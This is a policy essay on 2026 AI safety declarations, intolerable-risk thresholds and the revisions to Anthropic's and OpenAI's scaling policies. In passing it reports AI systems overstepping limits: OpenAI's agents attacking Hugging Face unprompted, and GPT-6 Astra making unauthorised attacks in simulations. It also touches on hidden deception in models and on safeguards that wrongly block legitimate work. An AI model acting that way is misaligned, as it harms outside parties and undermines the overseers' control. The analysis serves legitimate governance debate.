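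The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, including SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. The list was still open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It left out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all civil society groups.

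OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call appear on the Dutch list, though others may have joined later or may never have been asked.

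The largest powers have not all signed any of these texts:

| Text | What it contains on thresholds | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | A plan to identify them | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | A note of the earlier voluntary commitments | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | A possible institution to convene states when AI crosses them | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
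| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nothing specific | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

In the most concrete promise in the November text, developers commit to build mechanisms for stopping models under their control, including during training and internal use. The promise therefore extends beyond released products and covers the situation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, the declaration sets no threshold at which a company must use the mechanism. A developer could keep its promise by building the mechanism and still decide for itself, during an emergency, whether the situation was serious enough to use it.

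The promise on outside testing has more qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic's existing practice was substantial, since it had already given METR employee-level access by then. A company with no outside evaluators might not have to do anything new to keep the promise.

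The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which could eventually include thresholds. If Britain set a limit on uplift for biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have promised to respect it, at least where British authorities had jurisdiction. The promise has no effect where a country has no such standard, and September's voluntary White House accord would not fill that gap in the United States, where both developers are based.

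On early warning, the declaration's signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Governments could decide to count a model crossing a capability threshold as such a signal. In the OECD survey, experts agreed that a company whose model crosses such a threshold should notify an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). But the declaration doesn't define the signals, and its signatories commit only to exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

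They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", altering a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This problem led Raman and colleagues to want some limits to apply regardless of safeguards. The November signatories say it is important to address the problem while preserving the benefits of open models, but don't propose a point at which a developer should keep the weights private.

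CeSIA, which co-runs the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. CeSIA campaigns for enforceable red lines and was never likely to be satisfied with a voluntary text, but its criticism is fair. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. That flexibility probably made the declaration easier to sign, but it will make a common limit harder to agree on.

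### Which ideas reached the official texts

Several ideas in the September and November texts resemble the researchers' and campaigners' proposals, but officials could have taken them from company policies or other industries instead.

| Idea | Who had proposed it | What governments did with it by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Venice scientists, AI Safety Connect and others | Included it in both texts, with qualifications in November |
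| Shutdown mechanisms | AI Safety Connect, as a task for governments | Accepted a promise from companies to build them |
| Early warnings before a limit | Venice scientists, Shanghai framework | Left the warning signs undefined |
| A numerical risk tolerance | SaferAI | Left it out |
| A limit on uplift | UC Berkeley | Left it out |
| Red lines | Scientists and campaign groups | Left them out |

Most of the ideas that governments adopted concern procedure. Governments can agree to publish test results in a common format without deciding how many extra deaths a year would be tolerable, and a minister who signs such an agreement has little to defend at home. Setting a numerical tolerance would require governments to answer that question publicly, and any figure above zero would attract bad press.

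This order is also technically defensible, because two governments cannot apply the same limit if they measure uplift against different baselines. A common method has to come first or at the same time. SaferAI's head, Henry Papadatos, signed the November declaration even though it has no risk tolerance, which suggests that he considered it a step worth taking. The danger is that work on methods could continue indefinitely, since evaluators can always improve a test and the declaration gives no date by which governments must use the results to set a limit.

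The 2025 Paris statement covered ethical AI, fair access and the integrity of information, which overlap with the broader harms on UC Berkeley's list, but it set aims rather than limits. By November 2026 the focus had narrowed to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Recent incidents probably explain much of this narrowing. They may also explain why both 2026 texts concentrate on oversight and incident reports, since it is easier to respond to past attacks than to set limits for harms that have not yet occurred, such as an epidemic.

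The EU's code of practice, with its written risk tiers, is still the closest match to the proposals in a binding system. No text from Paris or from the September leaders matches them as closely.

### The request for red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call's organisers had given governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines, and the early reactions encouraged them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser from CeSIA, wrote after a UN Security Council session in September 2025 that almost all its members favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines". A country could fit that description by supporting some regulation while rejecting every red line on the organisers' list. The most specific demand he quotes comes from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Such a ban would limit how armies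 use AI but would not restrict what companies develop.

Discussions continued outside the main summits. At the end of 2025, The Future Society held closed sessions at its Athens Roundtable on possible diplomatic routes to measurable and enforceable red lines. Segerie's CV (2026) lists a workshop on unacceptable risks with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO, and a February 2026 meeting at UNESCO that reached consensus on the "political bottlenecks" for red lines. That consensus is useful for planning a campaign, but it falls far short of agreement on a red line.

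At another workshop, in March 2026, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds and discussed harmonising them. This may be the more productive approach, because governments would find it easier to adopt a limit that several leading companies already share than to invent one. However, the companies might settle on the loosest of their existing limits.

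The November declaration came seven weeks before the deadline and was the best remaining opportunity to meet it. The organisers had suggested treaty talks among willing states as one way forward, but the nine states that signed this text on frontier AI did not open negotiations. The September leaders had only asked UN members to explore creating an institution. An agreement on operational red lines by the end of the year therefore looked out of reach.

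Britain has said it will take the subject to the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI near the top of the agenda, according to Libnanews. The United States and China are both members, so the G20 could at least bring together the governments of most frontier developers. But it usually works by consensus, so either country could block a common limit.

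## The objection that thresholds license dangerous development

Some of the people most worried about frontier AI oppose intolerable-risk thresholds, or at least the kind that companies have adopted. They fear that a published limit works as a licence, because a developer can keep building dangerous models and cite the limit as proof that it is acting responsibly.

Simeon Campos, who later co-wrote SaferAI's framework, raised this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). In a responsible scaling policy, a company sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards it needs before crossing each one. Anthropic had published the first such policy a month earlier.

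### What a limit permits

People tend to read a limit as approval of anything below it. Campos objected even to the name "responsible scaling", because it implies that a company will keep scaling its models whatever its tests find. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He also pointed out that Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a probability, and that it matters a great deal whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

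He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels, would cause human extinction. Some answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. He wrote that at 1%, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name. These were informal guesses, but the lack of a disaster since Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is little evidence against them, because even at 5% a year, the chance of avoiding extinction over the following 18 months would be 93%.

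Other industries deal with this problem by adding a duty to keep reducing risk below the limit, as in the British "as low as reasonably practicable" standard that GovAI's researchers describe. If a developer's limit is 1% and its model's estimated risk is 0.8%, the developer already meets the limit. The British standard would still require it to add a cheap filter that would cut the risk to 0.2%. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise only to stay below their thresholds.

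A duty like this could work even where risk estimates are poor, because a regulator can ask whether a better safeguard exists and what it costs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises a weak version of this. The company will make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

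Campos also expected companies to push governments to adopt the weak version of these policies, and thought there would be too little time to correct the mistake. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, agreed in his reply that the existing policies were insufficient. But he thought putting them into law would make better laws easier to pass later, since AI's growing economic impact would keep giving politicians new reasons to act.

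Both views were partly right. Regulation did follow the company policies, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the EU. But California's law and the EU's code of practice still let each company choose its own thresholds.

### A stop with conditions

The Seoul companies promised to treat severe risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so they can continue development if their mitigations are adequate. Campaigners who think nobody can yet make the most advanced AI safe want a prohibition instead. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*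 (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

This prohibition has conditions too. The signatories would lift it once there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens by default and who decides:

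| | What happens by default | What would change it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Development continues | The company can't keep risk below its thresholds | The company |
| Superintelligence statement | Development stops | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Scientists and the public |

The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is common. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic says it has added safeguards in such cases. A less cautious company could interpret the same results as permission to continue, whereas unclear results would leave a prohibition in place.

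A ban on superintelligence would still need thresholds. Someone would have to judge whether a model in training was approaching superintelligence, which would require capability tests and a limit set well before the danger point. A ban on superintelligence alone would also allow a model that could help someone start an epidemic but was worse than people at most other tasks.

Hubinger made his main defence of conditional limits in *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, so they should campaign to write that condition into company policies and then into law. Those who want a permanent stop could campaign for conditions that are almost impossible to meet. He thought "pause AI" was too vague for a government to act on, while a specific test would give campaigners an early success to build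 on.

In Hubinger's plan, companies would stop at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would then make this compulsory. For models that might be able to take over from people, he wanted companies' policies to admit that nobody yet knew what evidence would be enough to show the models were safe. Companies would have to stop there until researchers understood the models' internal workings well enough to rule out hidden deception.

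He also thought companies would more readily accept strict conditions that applied only to future models, because people give up possible future profits more easily than present ones. This is probably true, but it is also a weakness of the plan, because once the future model arrives, the profits are real and the company has a strong reason to change the conditions.

For some risks, Raman and colleagues want a limit that applies regardless of safeguards. A company could not avoid such a limit by arguing that its filters were good enough, although it could still dispute whether its model had crossed the limit.

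### Anthropic's changes to its pledge

Campos worried most about what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company exceed its own limits if it believes that less responsible companies would otherwise get ahead. He argued that the clause "kills commitments" because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He credited Anthropic with including only a weakened version.

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". In its second policy, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and the main text sounded much firmer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.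 In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West summed up the pledge as a promise to stop building AI that Anthropic could not control.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this commitment. These are the main changes:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Don't train or deploy, unless the competitor clause applies | Publish a risk report, and delay only in two situations |
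| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | AI can do the job of an entry-level researcher | AI can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's promise to delay covers two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models, such as one that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. In the second, all competitors with such a model can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has to catch up with them. Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, although commercial pressure would be strongest then. In April, the company added that it "would strongly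 consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it to very little.

Anthropic said it made the change because test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for example, considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

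Williams and Freund report another reason, which applies to any strict threshold. If crossing it leads to a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has an incentive not to admit that its model has crossed it. They disliked Anthropic's update at first but came to see it as more honest than retaining a promise that the company would probably have broken. They also feared that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their policies.

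The case supports the objection that whoever sets a limit can move it. It also confirms the prediction of a reviewer who, commenting on Hubinger's essay in early 2025, doubted that voluntary policies would make a company pause on its own until its models were reasonably safe. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan. But the first step was supposed to last until governments took over, and Anthropic gave up the pledge before that happened.

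Moving a threshold can be harder to notice than dropping a pledge. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026. The July revision, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specified how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress used to multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, but would now multiply it by only 3 without AI's help. If AI brings the figure back to 9, it has doubled the pace, from one tripling a year to two. But Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before.

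This definition is defensible, since Anthropic wants the threshold to detect self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. But the company wrote it while its models were approaching the threshold, and by November one METR researcher thought the models seemed to have crossed it. An outside body should have to approve such changes, even when the company's reasons are good.

Anthropic may not be unusual. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. Publishing a threshold still has some value, because outsiders could compare the two versions of Anthropic's and criticise the change. A company that had never published a limit could have made the same decision without anyone noticing. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide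 which developers must make a case for safety and whether it is good enough.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

A developer can usually confirm that a model has a dangerous capability only after building it. By then, someone might steal it, or it might already have caused an accident. Campos wanted independent experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before the tests for Anthropic's next safety level gave any warning.

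OpenAI was in this position in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the past few days. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. The company had therefore been working with the model before it knew which controls the work required.

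On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release, but it does not require OpenAI to withhold it.

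AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September. That was two days after the company confirmed the rating and four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber tools to a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards were meant to prevent both misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model.

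The release shows how little a threshold restricts a developer that judges its own safeguards. OpenAI could release the model once it considered its safeguards strong enough, even though "Critical" sounds like a point at which a company stops. OpenAI may have been right. But AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and this finding became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's approval, the regulator could have considered that evidence before the release.

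The threshold did have some effect, however. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to both the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much the threshold alone contributed. The case fits fairly well with the claim in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that responsible scaling policies create urgency and make a pause more likely, but that voluntary ones are no substitute for regulation.

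Under SaferAI's proposal, OpenAI would have had to forecast Astra's capabilities before the main training run, and might have put the stricter controls in place first.

### Present harms and existing law

Other critics think that thresholds for catastrophes distract governments from harms that are already happening. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting.

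AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the leaders' call of September 2026 for a similar reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself, according to cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies could carry on as before. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. He said the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

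Spielkamp is right that governments don't need a new threshold to investigate an attack on a real company. Prosecution might be difficult, since hacking laws usually require intent and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But legislators could amend those laws much faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. Liability also gives a developer a reason to reduce risk at every level of capability, so it doesn't appear to permit everything below a limit.

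But liability works badly for the largest disasters. If an epidemic caused $1 trillion of damage and the developer had $100 billion, it could pay for only a tenth of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the epidemic. Executives may also take the risk if they think nobody could trace the epidemic to their model. Thresholds are most useful for harms that courts cannot put right, while existing law is better suited to fraud, discrimination and ordinary hacking.

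Thresholds can cover both catastrophes and present harms, as UC Berkeley's list and the Global Call's examples do. The criticism that a focus on catastrophes neglects present harms applies better to company policies, which deal mainly with catastrophic risks. Anthropic's February revision of its policy narrowed the list further by removing radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The cost of strict limits

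Thresholds can also be too strict. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them before criminals use them, and withholding it deprives defenders of that help. Even safeguards that allow a release can disrupt ordinary work. Axios reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse and stop long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

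Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows well. For example, holding a model back for three months might cost $2 billion in lost benefits but prevent a possible $500 billion disaster. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it were above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. If the risk is estimated at 0.4% but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the delay could be worth ten times its cost or only a tenth of it.

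This uncertainty is not a good reason to ignore the limit. A short delay only postpones most of the benefits, whereas a large epidemic would kill people who never agreed to the risk. But a long delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped to develop medicines or protect hospitals from attack. If the main danger is misuse, a regulator could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders and researchers use the model while it stays off the general market. Vetting users does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself will act without permission.
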